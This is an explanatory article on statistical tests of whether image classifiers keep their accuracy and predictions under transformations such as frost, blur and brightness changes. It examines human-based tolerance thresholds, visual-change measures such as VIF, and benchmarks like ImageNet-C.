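# Bootstrap tests of whether an image classifier's accuracy and predictions survive image transformations

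## What the tests measure: accuracy loss and prediction agreement

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The list may hold two labels, such as "car" and "not car", or a thousand, as in the standard task on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn their parameters from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. The usual measure of a classifier's performance is accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly.

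An image classifier that is accurate on clean photographs may be less accurate in use, where frost on a windscreen, an unfocused lens, poor light or file compression can alter the image before the classifier runs. People can still recognise the objects in most of these images. Testers imitate these conditions with transformations to check whether a classifier still labels the objects correctly. A transformation changes an image according to one or more adjustable parameters, such as the radius of a blur or the thickness of artificial frost. One original image yields many transformed versions, one for each setting.

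The tests run the classifier on the original images and their transformed versions, then compare the results in two ways. Accuracy loss is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the transformed images, so it is positive when the classifier does worse on the transformed images. Prediction agreement is the share of images that the classifier labels the same before and after transformation, whether or not the label is correct.

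Both are proportions that a tester can only estimate. A system's safety depends on how the classifier performs on the population, all the images of the relevant kind that it might receive, but the tester has only a sample of perhaps a few thousand. Suppose a classifier labels 1,880 of 2,000 test images correctly, an accuracy of 94.0%. Another 2,000 images from the same population would give a slightly different figure. The standard error is how much the estimate would typically vary from one such test set to the next. For a proportion p measured on N images it is √(p(1 − p)/N), which here is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 2,000) = 0.0053, or about half a percentage point. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images. The formula assumes that the images are independent random draws from the population, so it does not hold for consecutive frames of one video. It also does not account for the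 bias from testing only on daylight photographs when the population includes images taken at night.

### Human performance as the yardstick

The tests come from software engineering, where a team normally checks a component against a written requirement. Vision components based on machine learning mostly lack one, because developers turn to machine learning when they cannot specify the task. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) aimed to write requirements for safety-critical vision that a program could check automatically. They cite crashes in which Tesla cars misclassified emergency vehicles as one reason for doing so. They also argue that earlier robustness checks mostly covered changes that people can barely see, while the changes that matter on a road are often large and obvious.

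They let people set the limit. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision about it, the change should not affect the classifier's output either. The idea goes back to *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, a 2020 position paper by much the same group, Hu, Salay and colleagues. In a small demonstration, they added random noise to one street photograph, too faint for a person to notice. YOLO v4, a widely used program that finds and labels objects in a scene, then labelled a road sign as a traffic light. It also detected a car that it had missed in the original. Because one error appeared and another disappeared, the number of errors could have stayed the same even though the output had changed. A single photograph proves little about how often this happens, but it shows why the later work measures both accuracy loss and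 prediction agreement.

For their 2022 study, Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people original and transformed photographs, each for a fifth of a second, and asked them whether they saw a car. From the replies they estimated a tolerated range for each transformation, meaning the amounts of visual change, on a scale from 0 to 1, that cause no measurable drop in human performance. For artificial frost, the resulting requirements are that the classifier's recognition accuracy should not decrease at visual changes up to and including 0.84, and that the percentage of labels it preserves should not decrease at visual changes up to and including 0.91.

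Systematically specifying safety requirements is still among the most significant challenges for machine learning in safety-critical systems, according to *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025). The two frost sentences are at least definite, but each also needs a precise meaning for "not decrease", and the two meanings differ.

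### Accuracy must not fall

Write f for the classifier, f* for the function that gives every image its true label, and P_X for the population of original images. A test pair arises as follows. Draw an image x from P_X, and draw a parameter setting c at random from those under test. Compute the transformed image x′ = T(x, c), where T is the transformation. Keep the pair (x, x′) if its visual change is no greater than t_c, the upper end of the tolerated range for accuracy. Now let m₀ be the accuracy of f on the originals and mₜ its accuracy on the transformed images in the pairs that remain. The requirement is

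mₜ ≥ m₀.

Hu and colleagues call this requirement correctness-preservation and measure it by the accuracy loss, Δm = m₀ − mₜ. A classifier exactly meets the requirement when Δm is zero and exceeds it when Δm is negative. A positive Δm is the amount by which the classifier falls short.

A tester needs a true label for every original image. The transformed image keeps that label, which is reasonable only while the object stays recognisable. The tolerated range also ensures this. It would be unfair to count a classifier as wrong for missing a car under frost so thick that people cannot see the car either.

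The requirement concerns averages, so a classifier can meet it while losing accuracy under heavy frost if it gains enough under light frost. It can also mislabel a photograph that it labelled correctly before if it corrects a different one. Some transformations can increase accuracy, making Δm negative. For example, brightening a dark photograph can make its contents easier to recognise.

### Agreement, and what to compare it with

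The agreement requirement does not need true labels. Labels cost money, and a firm that collects road video will have them for only a small part of it. For a pair (x, x′), let d be 0 if f returns the same label for both images and 1 otherwise. Prediction agreement, s, is one minus the average of d over the population of pairs, which is the share of pairs for which f returns matching labels.

By analogy with accuracy, the test for agreement would compare agreement on transformed images with agreement on originals. Agreement on originals is 100% for any classifier without built-in randomness, regardless of its accuracy, because it returns the same label each time it runs on the same file. The requirement would therefore forbid even one changed label in the whole population, a standard that Hu and colleagues considered not necessarily achievable.

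Measurements by other researchers support them. *Lost in Translation* (2024) describes tests that only moved the photograph sideways by one pixel. The most accurate network in the comparison, DINOv2, scored below 85% on a nearest-neighbour version of consistency, which measures how often the output stays the same after a random shift. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes to small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Averaged over four convolutional networks, a two-degree rotation changed 9.8% of the predicted labels, a 10% increase in brightness changed 2.8%, and resaving the picture as a JPEG of ordinary quality changed 21.7%. To check that such changes were harmless, they had a vision-language model classify 360 altered images from three datasets, and it gave the original class every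 time.

So Hu and colleagues put a baseline in place of the originals. They rank the pairs by visual change and take those at the bottom of the ranking, up to a cut-off ε. When they estimate the human thresholds they set ε at the 5th percentile, which makes the baseline s₀ the agreement on the 5% of pairs that differ least. Write sₜ for agreement over all pairs with visual change up to t_p, the upper end of the tolerated range for agreement. The requirement, which they call prediction-preservation, is

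sₜ ≥ s₀,

and the agreement loss is Δs = s₀ − sₜ. As with accuracy, zero or less is good. The extension of the method to programs that locate objects, documented in *Reliability Requirements*, keeps the same comparison with minimally transformed images.

To formally pass either requirement, a classifier needs an upper 95% bound on the loss that is at or below zero, not just a favourable estimate. The test computes this bound from many bootstrap batches, which are random resamples of the test images.

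### Three photographs

Hu and colleagues illustrate the two definitions with an example small enough to work by hand. It uses ResNet50, a standard network for classifying ImageNet images, and three photographs. Changing the brightness of each photograph twice gives six transformed images.

ResNet50 labels one of the three originals correctly, so m₀ = 1/3. It labels two of the six transformed images correctly, so mₜ = 2/6 = 1/3. The accuracy loss is zero, so the accuracy requirement holds.

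The agreement test compares each transformed image with its own original. Five of the six keep the original's label, so sₜ = 5/6, or about 83%. Five per cent of six pairs is less than one pair, so Hu and colleagues set the cut-off at the median here and use the three least-changed pairs as the baseline. All three keep their label, so s₀ = 3/3. Agreement loss is 1 − 5/6 = 1/6, about 17 percentage points, and the agreement requirement fails.

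The single changed prediction must have gone from one wrong label to another. Each original has two transformed versions, so two of the six predictions would be correct if none had changed, and two are correct. A change from right to wrong or from wrong to right would have altered that count. Switching between wrong labels does not affect accuracy, but it can matter in some uses. A system that brakes for pedestrians and steers around cones behaves differently when it mistakes a dog for a pedestrian than when it mistakes the dog for a cone, although both labels are wrong.

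### The direction built into the baseline

The baseline solves the problem of the original that always agrees with itself, and it brings a peculiarity of its own. The least-changed 5% of pairs belong to the tested range too. If s_rest stands for agreement on the other 95%, then

sₜ = 0.05 s₀ + 0.95 s_rest, and therefore Δs = 0.95 (s₀ − s_rest).

Agreement loss is zero or negative only if the classifier keeps its labels at least as often on the heavily changed pairs as on the barely changed ones. For almost any classifier, one would expect agreement to fall steadily as visual change grows. If it does, every level of change in the 95% has lower agreement than every level in the baseline, so s₀ is larger than s_rest and Δs is positive, however small the slope.

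A classifier can miss the requirement even though most engineers would prefer it to one that meets it, as two hypothetical classifiers show. Classifier A keeps every label at the bottom of the range of visual change, and its agreement falls in a straight line to 98% for the most heavily changed pairs. Its average agreement over the range is 99.0% and its baseline is 99.95%, so it misses the requirement with an agreement loss of 0.95 percentage points. Classifier B changes one label in ten at every level of visual change, even the slightest. Its agreement is 90% everywhere, so its agreement loss is zero and it meets the requirement exactly.

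In the population, only a flat or irregular curve can satisfy the agreement requirement. An irregular curve would have to dip at the low end and recover further up. This is conceivable, because the size of a change can be a poor guide to its effect. In Kalita and Singh's figures, re-saving as JPEG moved the CIFAR-10 pixel values about half as far as the brightness change did but altered nearly eight times as many labels. That comparison is between different transformations, however, and within a single one agreement would be expected to decline steadily. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) build this expectation into their method in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, a later study from the same group. They fit a curve of agreement against visual change, constrained to start at 100% and never rise, and report its average height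 over the whole scale from 0 to 1, with no least-changed baseline. Any such curve that is not flat over the tested range automatically fails the 2022 requirement.

The 2022 definition is meant to hold machines to the human standard, but it gives people more latitude. Its defence is that human agreement shows no measurable drop within the tolerated range, so a designer should aim for a flat curve, and classifier A fails because it declines where people do not. But that range ends where a statistical test detects a drop, so a slight decline in human agreement can go undetected, while the classifier must show a loss of zero or less. A classifier with precisely the human curve could therefore miss the requirement. This means a tester can learn very little from the positive sign of Δs, and should get much more from its size, read alongside s₀ and sₜ.

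A classifier can also meet the requirement by luck, because s₀ is estimated from a sample. With 2,000 pairs, the least-changed 5% is 100 pairs. If true agreement on those pairs is 99%, the standard error of s₀ is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 100), or about one percentage point, and a single changed label moves s₀ by a full point. If the sampled baseline pairs happen to show unusually low agreement, the requirement becomes easier to meet. Hu and colleagues report that a classifier listed as ANT_SIN kept 99.0% of its labels under the lightest frost and 99.27% over the whole tolerated range, an agreement loss of −0.27 points. In the one case where they give the numbers, they used 10,000 pairs in all. With that many, the baseline would consist of 500 pairs and s₀ would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is larger than the apparent advantage, so chance is enough to explain it.

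### Two thousand images

A larger invented example shows how the two measures relate. A tester has 2,000 labelled images and makes one transformed version of each. The classifier labels 1,880 originals (94.0%) and 1,860 transformed images (93.0%) correctly, so the accuracy loss is 1.0 percentage point. The pairs of original and transformed images fall into five kinds.

| Label on the original | Label on the transformed image | Number of pairs | Same label? |
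|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 1,820 | yes |
| correct | wrong | 60 | no |
| wrong | correct | 40 | no |
| wrong | the same wrong label | 60 | yes |
| wrong | a different wrong label | 20 | no |

The label changes in 60 + 40 + 20 = 120 pairs, or 6.0%, so agreement is 94.0%. Accuracy on the originals is also 94.0%, but this is a coincidence. Agreement counts the 1,820 pairs that are correct both times and the 60 that are given the same wrong label both times, while accuracy on the originals counts the 1,820 and the 60 that are correct only before the transformation.

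The table has no column for visual change, so it doesn't show which 100 pairs changed least and form the baseline. To meet the agreement requirement, Δs must be zero or less, so agreement among those pairs can be at most 94%, with the label changing in at least six of them. If it changed in only five, Δs would be one percentage point and the requirement would fail.

A hundred of the 2,000 images are discordant pairs, meaning the classifier gets one version right and the other wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which compares an old model with its replacement on the same images, uses the term negative flip for a correct prediction that becomes wrong and positive flip for a wrong one that becomes correct. The same arithmetic applies when comparing two versions of an image instead of two models.

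### How far the two measures can part

Let L be the share of pairs that go from correct to wrong, G the share that go from wrong to correct, and W the share that go from one wrong label to another. Losses lower accuracy, gains raise it, and moves between wrong labels leave it alone, while all three count as changed predictions:

Δm = L − G

1 − s = L + G + W

Subtracting the upper line from the lower gives

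(1 − s) − Δm = 2G + W.

Neither G nor W can be negative, so accuracy loss cannot exceed the share of changed predictions. In the example, the loss is 1.0 point and the changed share is 6.0%. The 5.0-point difference equals 2G + W, where G is the 2.0% of predictions that change from wrong to right and W is the 1.0% that change from one wrong label to another. The two measures are equal only if G and W are both zero. When the classifier has just two labels, W is always zero because a wrong prediction can only change to the right label.

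A tester without labels can still use prediction agreement to bound the accuracy loss. If predictions agree on 94% of a set of pairs, accuracy on those pairs can fall by at most six percentage points, whatever the true labels are. The actual loss is often well below this bound, and the bound doesn't measure how accurate the classifier was on the original images.

The share of changed predictions also has an upper limit. If the label changes, at least one of the two labels must be wrong, so the share cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. With errors of 6% before and 7% after, between 1% and 13% of the predictions can have changed, or 20 to 260 images. The same limits apply to two models that label the same data. The share of predictions on which they differ is called churn, and *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) gives the sum of the error rates as its upper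 bound. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%, which may disagree on as little as 1% of cases or as much as 19%.

A classifier can therefore keep its accuracy and still change many labels. If the transformation corrects all 120 of the original errors in the 2,000 images but causes errors on 120 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, accuracy stays at 94.0%. Accuracy loss is zero, yet 240 labels have changed and agreement has dropped to 88%. More labels can change in this way when accuracy is lower. At an accuracy of 60%, the same kind of exchange could alter 80% of the predictions, and Δm would still be zero.

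An exchange this extreme is unlikely in practice, but milder ones occur. Under added Gaussian noise, Shen and colleagues found that one vision transformer had higher average accuracy than a competing convolutional network but lower average agreement. They conclude that the transformer gives the same image different labels before and after the noise. They regard this as a concern in deployment, where true labels are scarce and stability is one of the few things operators can observe. However, the convolutional network's higher agreement may partly reflect repeated mistakes, since giving an image the same wrong label before and after the noise counts as agreement.

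A classifier can keep most of its predictions when images change and still be wrong often, so agreement scores alone can make it look more dependable than it is. Kalita and Singh tested seven networks on retinal scans with four possible diagnoses. Accuracy was between 57% and 66%, so every network was wrong on more than a third of the scans, yet the networks kept between 91% and 94% of their labels under the six mild changes. One of the six, the small rotation, left these images exactly as they were; without it, the agreement figures would be about 90% to 92%.

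The poster version of *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, by Hu, Marsso and colleagues, warns that a classifier that meets only the agreement requirement might preserve incorrect decisions and change correct ones. It adds that a classifier that meets only the accuracy requirement may correctly recognise different objects before and after the transformation. Since each image has one true label, this must mean that the classifier labels the same number of images correctly as before, but different ones.

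Because the limits follow from arithmetic, they can also be used to check published figures, provided that accuracy and agreement refer to the same pairs. Hu and colleagues tested seven CIFAR-10 classifiers under JPEG compression, with the same tolerated range, up to 0.60, for both requirements. For the RLAT classifier, they report accuracy of 99.27% before compression and 94.43% after. At least 4.84% of its labels must therefore have changed, but the reported agreement of 97.73% means that only 2.27% did. For RLATAugMixNoJSD, the accuracies are 99.42% and 96.59%, so at most 0.58% + 3.41% = 3.99% of the labels can have changed, but the reported agreement of 93.65% means that 6.35% did. The other five classifiers fall within their limits.

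Differences between random draws are unlikely to explain gaps of more than two points. Unless the accuracy and agreement figures came from different images or different label sets, each of these two rows contains an error. This matters because Hu and colleagues cite RLATAugMixNoJSD, which ranks second of the seven on accuracy loss and last on agreement loss, as evidence that the agreement requirement reveals weaknesses that accuracy does not. Their other example, an ImageNet classifier listed as resnext101_a+d, ranks first of six on accuracy loss under Gaussian noise and fifth on agreement loss. Its figures do satisfy both limits, though its agreement loss is only 0.1 percentage points.

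## How the transformed test images are chosen

Accuracy loss and agreement loss are averages over pairs of images, so they depend on which pairs are tested. Hu and colleagues use a program to draw the pairs at random. The program still needs a list of transformations, a scale for how badly each one degrades an image, an upper limit on that scale, and a rule for how often to draw mild and severe changes. The balance between mild and severe changes can decide the result on its own, and Hu and colleagues give less evidence for it than for their other choices.

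### From a transformation to a test pair

They collected 50 transformations from Albumentations, a software library for editing images, and ImageNet-C, a widely used robustness benchmark. They compared these with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision, of which 954 apply to single images. Defocus blur, for instance, matches an entry about the camera's focus. Forty-five of the transformations matched the checklist, and 31 of those could vary continuously. Where several matched the same entry, they used only one, which left eight: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, Gaussian noise (random variation added to the pixels), JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change. *What to Check* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) is a later paper specifically about how to select transformations.

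For a given transformation, the program draws an image and a parameter setting, applies the transformation, and keeps the resulting test pair only if Δv is within the tolerated range, as described in the previous section. Otherwise, it draws again. Every allowed setting is equally likely.

The program can redraw only the setting or redraw the image as well, and the choice affects the result. Suppose 90% of settings stay within the range for half of the images, but only 30% do for the other half. If the program also redraws the image, the first half makes up 75% of the final pairs. Suppose also that the classifier is 98% accurate on the first half and 90% accurate on the second, and that the transformation has no effect on it. Accuracy is then 94% on the originals and 96% on the transformed images, an apparent gain of two points that comes only from the changed mix of images.

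The formal definition in Hu and colleagues' paper corresponds to replacing both. Their procedure makes one transformed image for every original drawn, which amounts to replacing only the setting and avoids the problem. The procedure is therefore the better version to use when reimplementing the test.

### Scoring visual change

Δv builds on two measures from research on image quality because transformation parameters and simple pixel differences are poor scales for visible change. The same increase in brightness can improve a dark photograph and ruin a bright one, and blur radius and JPEG quality settings have no common unit. Pixel differences match poorly with what people notice.

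The main measure is visual information fidelity (VIF). In *Image Information and Visual Quality*, Sheikh and Bovik model human vision as a noisy channel. They estimate how much information the brain could extract from the original image through that channel, and how much of that information it could still extract from the degraded image. VIF is the second amount divided by the first.

They calculate it on wavelet coefficients, numbers that record how strongly an image varies at a particular place, scale and direction. In their model, degradation multiplies each coefficient by a factor g and adds random noise with variance σ_v². For a single coefficient with variance σ², and with σ_n² for the noise of the visual system, the ratio comes to

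VIF = log(1 + g²σ² / (σ_v² + σ_n²)) / log(1 + σ² / σ_n²).

The full measure sums the numerator and denominator separately over all coefficients, then divides. For one coefficient with σ² = 100 and σ_n² = 1, halving it, as a blur might, gives log 26 / log 101 = 0.71. Leaving it at full strength but adding noise with variance 24 gives log 5 / log 101 = 0.35. An untouched image scores exactly 1, and increasing the contrast without adding noise (g > 1) gives a score above 1.

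VSNR, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, serves to catch changes that nobody can see. Chandler and Hemami (2007), in *VSNR*, first compute how strong a distortion must be before a viewer can detect it in a given photograph. If the distortion is too weak to see, VSNR is infinite. The definition of visual change is then:

- Δv = 0 if VSNR is infinite or VIF is greater than 1;
- Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise.

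Three sample pictures from Sheikh and Bovik illustrate the scale of Δv. The contrast-enhanced picture has a VIF of 1.10, so its Δv is 0. The heavily blurred picture has a VIF of 0.07 and a Δv of 0.93, and the heavily compressed one has a VIF of 0.10 and a Δv of 0.90.

An image can have a visual change of zero even when its file has changed a lot. Raising the contrast, for example, can alter almost every pixel but score zero because it does not make the picture worse for people. Such pairs join the least-changed group, which supplies the baseline for agreement. If 12% of pairs score zero, the 5th-percentile cut-off is also zero and the baseline group grows to 12% of the pairs.

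Shen and colleagues dropped VSNR in their 2024 version and defined Δv as 1 − VIF alone, with negative values set to zero. Noise too faint to see therefore has a Δv of exactly zero under the 2022 definition and slightly above zero under the 2024 one.

### Transformations outside the scale

VIF compares each coefficient with the one at the same position in the original image. Shifting, rotating or stretching an image moves its content, so a harmless rotation can register as a large loss of information. For this reason, Shen and colleagues limit Δv to pixel-level changes and leave geometric ones to future measures. This excludes the one-pixel shift and the two-degree rotation from the previous section, although both can change a classifier's labels. They also considered newer quality measures based on neural networks, which may cover more transformations. They chose VIF because they could tell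 from its mathematics which transformations it covers, while the scope of a learned measure can depend unpredictably on its training data.

Sheikh and Bovik report that their blur-and-noise model does not adequately reproduce how annoying JPEG damage looks at very low bit rates, where the picture breaks into visible blocks. The tolerated range for JPEG extends to 0.94, so it probably includes images for which Δv is least reliable. Calculating Δv also requires a clean original, so a tester cannot use it to score a photograph taken through real ice.

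### Where the human limit comes from

The tolerated range is supposed to end where people begin to do worse. Hu and colleagues located that point with their car-spotting experiment. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants saw each image briefly, then a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain. The researchers discarded answers from anyone who failed a qualification test or the checks for careless responses.

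The larger experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and transformed images for each of the eight transformations. The originals came from a pool of 13,000 photographs with cars and 13,000 without. Five people labelled every image, giving 5,000 answers on transformed images and 5,000 on originals per transformation, or 80,000 in all. A smaller experiment covered four transformations of CIFAR-10 images.

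No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, so nobody could identify a car in a frosted image by remembering another version. Human agreement therefore compares the answers of different people. If one person mistakes a distant van for a car and another does not, their answers differ even if the frost had no effect. Classifier agreement doesn't have this problem, because the same classifier labels both versions. The baseline partly corrects for differences between people, since they also disagree about the least-changed pairs.

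To turn the answers into a limit, the researchers sorted the pairs by Δv into intervals of equal width and computed human accuracy in each. They smoothed the results with a spline, a flexible curve that evens out random jumps. Then they ran a one-sided binomial test in each interval, which gives the probability of so few correct answers if people were still as accurate as on the original images. They set the limit for agreement the same way, using agreement on the least-changed 5% of pairs as the reference. For programs that locate objects, *Reliability Requirements* describes separate tests for precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects found), and uses the smaller of the two resulting ranges.

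These are the limits that Hu and colleagues list:

| Transformation | ImageNet, accuracy (t_c) | ImageNet, agreement (t_p) | CIFAR-10, accuracy (t_c) | CIFAR-10, agreement (t_p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
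| RGB colour change | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

Most of the ranges are wide. A blurred picture with a visual change of 0.93, like the one above, would fall within both limits for defocus blur. Each limit is also specific to one task and one kind of image. People tolerated a visual change from frost of up to 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but only up to 0.61 on the much coarser CIFAR-10 images, and a limit for spotting cars may not hold for telling dog breeds apart.

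The paper gives two sets of limits for brightness. Its table lists 0.87 for both requirements, but its text, which uses brightness as an example, gives 0.8 for accuracy and 0.86 for agreement. Rounding cannot explain the difference between 0.8 and 0.87. A tester who uses the brightness requirements should state which limits apply, and preferably run the test with both sets.

### How firm the limits are

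The inequality in the printed rule for choosing a limit appears to be reversed. Hu and colleagues write p_k for the result of the binomial test in interval k and t_k for the upper end of that interval, and they select the smallest t_k for which p_k ≥ 0.05. If p_k is an ordinary p-value, a small value is evidence that human performance has dropped, so the rule selects the first interval without such evidence. That would normally be the first interval of all, which would put the limit close to zero, but the published limits range from 0.28 to 0.98. Hu and colleagues also describe p_k as the probability that human performance in the interval is below the reference. That probability would be about one half where performance hasn't changed, so the rule would still select one of the first intervals. The sensible rule is p_k < 0.05 if p_k is a p-value, or p_k ≥ 0.95 if it is the probability they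 describe.

Even with the inequality corrected, the rule has a smaller problem. It returns the upper end of the interval where the drop appears, so the tolerated range includes that interval. The lower end would be the more natural limit.

Even with the right rule, the limit is an estimate. If 1,000 pairs are spread evenly over 40 intervals and each pair gets five answers, each interval has 125 answers. If people are 95% accurate on the originals, the binomial test needs at least 11 wrong answers in an interval, an accuracy of 91.2% or lower, to detect a drop. When true accuracy has fallen three points, to 92%, the test has only about a 42% chance of detecting it. The chance may be lower in practice, because five answers about one photograph carry less information than answers about five photographs. A tolerated range can therefore extend well past the point where people start making more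 mistakes. The human curves in Shen and colleagues, based on 7,718 participants and 16 categories, show this kind of slow decline before a steeper fall.

Chance can also make the range too short. With 40 tests at the 5% level and no real drop anywhere, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 87%, and the search stops at the first one. Smoothing reduces this risk by pooling neighbouring intervals, but the smoothed values are no longer the plain counts of right and wrong answers that a binomial test assumes. The agreement limits are also weaker because their reference value comes from only 50 pairs per transformation. This may partly explain why the contrast limit for agreement is far below the one for accuracy on ImageNet and well above it on CIFAR-10.

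Hu and colleagues checked whether the limits depend on the particular photographs. They drew two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, refitted the curves to each subset and compared them with the curves from the full data. The 83% confidence intervals overlapped for all eight transformations, so they concluded that the limits can be reused for other images from the same source.

The check was very easy to pass. When two estimates come from separate data, their 83% intervals fail to overlap roughly when the difference is significant at the 5% level. Here, though, each subset was part of the full data. If the intervals widen in the usual way as the sample shrinks, a subset would have to differ from the full data by nearly four standard errors of that difference before the intervals separated. Similar curves can also give different limits. Where human accuracy falls by only two points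 over a 0.2 range of Δv, a one-point error in the curve moves the crossing by 0.1.

The later test of the classifier treats t_c and t_p as exact. Its 95% bound covers the classifier's performance on images within the stated range, but doesn't account for error in the range itself. Repeating the test with the limit moved up and down by 0.05 or 0.1 is an easy way to check whether the conclusion depends on the limit.

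### The balance of mild and severe changes

Fixing the upper limit still leaves open how many pairs should lie near it. Imagine a classifier that labels 94% of original photographs correctly. Mild brightening helps with the underexposed ones and raises accuracy to 95%, while severe brightening washes out detail and lowers it to 90%. Both levels are within the tolerated range. If a share q of the pairs is severe, the accuracy loss in percentage points is

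Δm = 4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1.

| Share of severe changes | Accuracy on transformed images | Accuracy loss (points) | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.5% | −0.5 | met |
| 20% | 94.0% | 0 | just met |
| 50% | 92.5% | 1.5 | missed |
| 75% | 91.25% | 2.75 | missed |

These are population values, so more test images would not remove the difference. The classifier is the same in every row.

The verdict can switch in this way only because mild brightening improves accuracy. If both levels reduced accuracy, every mixture would show a loss above zero, but the mixture would still determine the size of the loss, which matters in any test that allows a small one. The mixture also determines the size of the agreement loss. If the classifier keeps 98% of its labels under mild brightening and 88% under severe, the least-changed pairs are all mild, so the agreement loss is 10q points, which is one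 point when a tenth of the pairs are severe and five when half are.

Real classifiers can have this kind of threshold. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add increasing amounts of snow, rain and fog to pictures of ten kinds of object. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network stayed near 95% up to a weather setting of 1.5 and started falling from 2.0, most of all in fog. A test that stopped at 1.5 would have missed the clear loss of accuracy between 2.0 and 3.0.

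Drawing every parameter value with equal probability, as Hu and colleagues do, still involves a choice, because the results depend on which parameter the program uses. A program that adds noise may take either the standard deviation of the noise or its variance. If the standard deviation runs from 0 to 1 and values above 0.5 count as severe, drawing the standard deviation uniformly makes half of the pairs severe. Drawing the variance uniformly makes three-quarters of them severe, because a standard deviation of 0.5 is a variance of 0.25. With the accuracies in the table, the loss would be 1.5 points if the program uses the standard deviation and 2.75 points if it uses the variance.

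They argue for uniform draws on the grounds that a transformation with several parameters can produce the same visual change in many ways, and drawing across the whole parameter space covers more of them. This is a good reason to vary the parameters widely, but it has no bearing on how often each degree of change occurs in use. They list the uniform distribution among the threats to the validity of their results, noting that heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics.

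### Five fixed severities

The most common alternative is to test at a few preset levels. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation photographs, which produced 75 altered copies of the set. A classifier's score for one corruption is its error summed over the five severities, all weighted equally, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network.

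"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by approximately how often they occur in the real world. Its benchmark substitutes equal weights for five chosen severity levels, which are not based on any measurement of that frequency. Unlike random draws, this design lets everyone test on identical files, so differences between two classifiers cannot come from different draws of frost or noise.

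However, the same severity number can mean different amounts of damage for different corruptions. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, applied 19 corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C to 5,000 photographs and measured the damage at each level. One measure was LPIPS, a learned score of perceptual difference that increases with the damage. At severity 1 it averaged 0.33 for Gaussian noise and 0.03 for spatter, which imitates liquid on the lens. Within one corruption, a higher severity can even score as less damaging. Elastic distortion, which stretches small regions of the image, scored 0.51 at severity 2 and 0.21 at severity 3. Quality measures should be read cautiously for geometric changes, but frost also did more damage at severity 3 than at severity 4 by a pixel-based measure.

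Transformations that look more severe to people may not be harder for a model either. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, glass blur reduced performance most at the low setting and least at the high one, on both datasets. Some researchers also leave out part of the severity scale. *SwordBench* (2026) excludes severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. Dropping one of five equally weighted levels changes the average, so "accuracy on ImageNet-C" can mean an average over different severity levels in different papers.

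### Equal weight for every degree of visual change

Shen and colleagues measured how much of the Δv scale ImageNet-C covers. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. For comparison, they generated their own test sets by drawing parameters uniformly, as in the 2022 method, but over the whole scale instead of the tolerated range.

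| Corruption | Scale covered by ImageNet-C | Scale covered by uniform parameter draws |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

ImageNet-C covers less even though it has 250,000 images per corruption against 50,000 in each of the new sets. The reason is the five preset levels. For Gaussian noise it has almost nothing below a visual change of 0.5. (They report using 40 bins, but all the percentages are multiples of 1/39. Their algorithm puts a pair with visual change v into bin number 39v, rounded down, so the fortieth bin can receive only pairs with a visual change of exactly 1, and it seems to have dropped out of the count.)

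Images can cover every bin and still be spread unevenly. A bin with 20 images counts as covered, but that is under 2% of the about 1,280 it would hold if 50,000 images were spread evenly. For brightness, uniform draws cover the entire scale, but most of the images have a visual change between 0.6 and 0.9, so averaging over them directly would mainly measure the classifier's performance under strong brightening. Shot noise and impulse noise instead have a gap at the mild end, because the amount of noise grows exponentially with the parameter.

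Shen and colleagues correct for this when they average. They still draw parameters uniformly, but they compute accuracy or agreement separately in each bin, fit the curve described in the previous section, and take the area under it. Every degree of visual change then counts equally, however many images fall there. If the mild and severe levels in the brightening example each cover half of the scale, each gets half of the weight. The units the program uses for noise or brightness don't affect this weighting.

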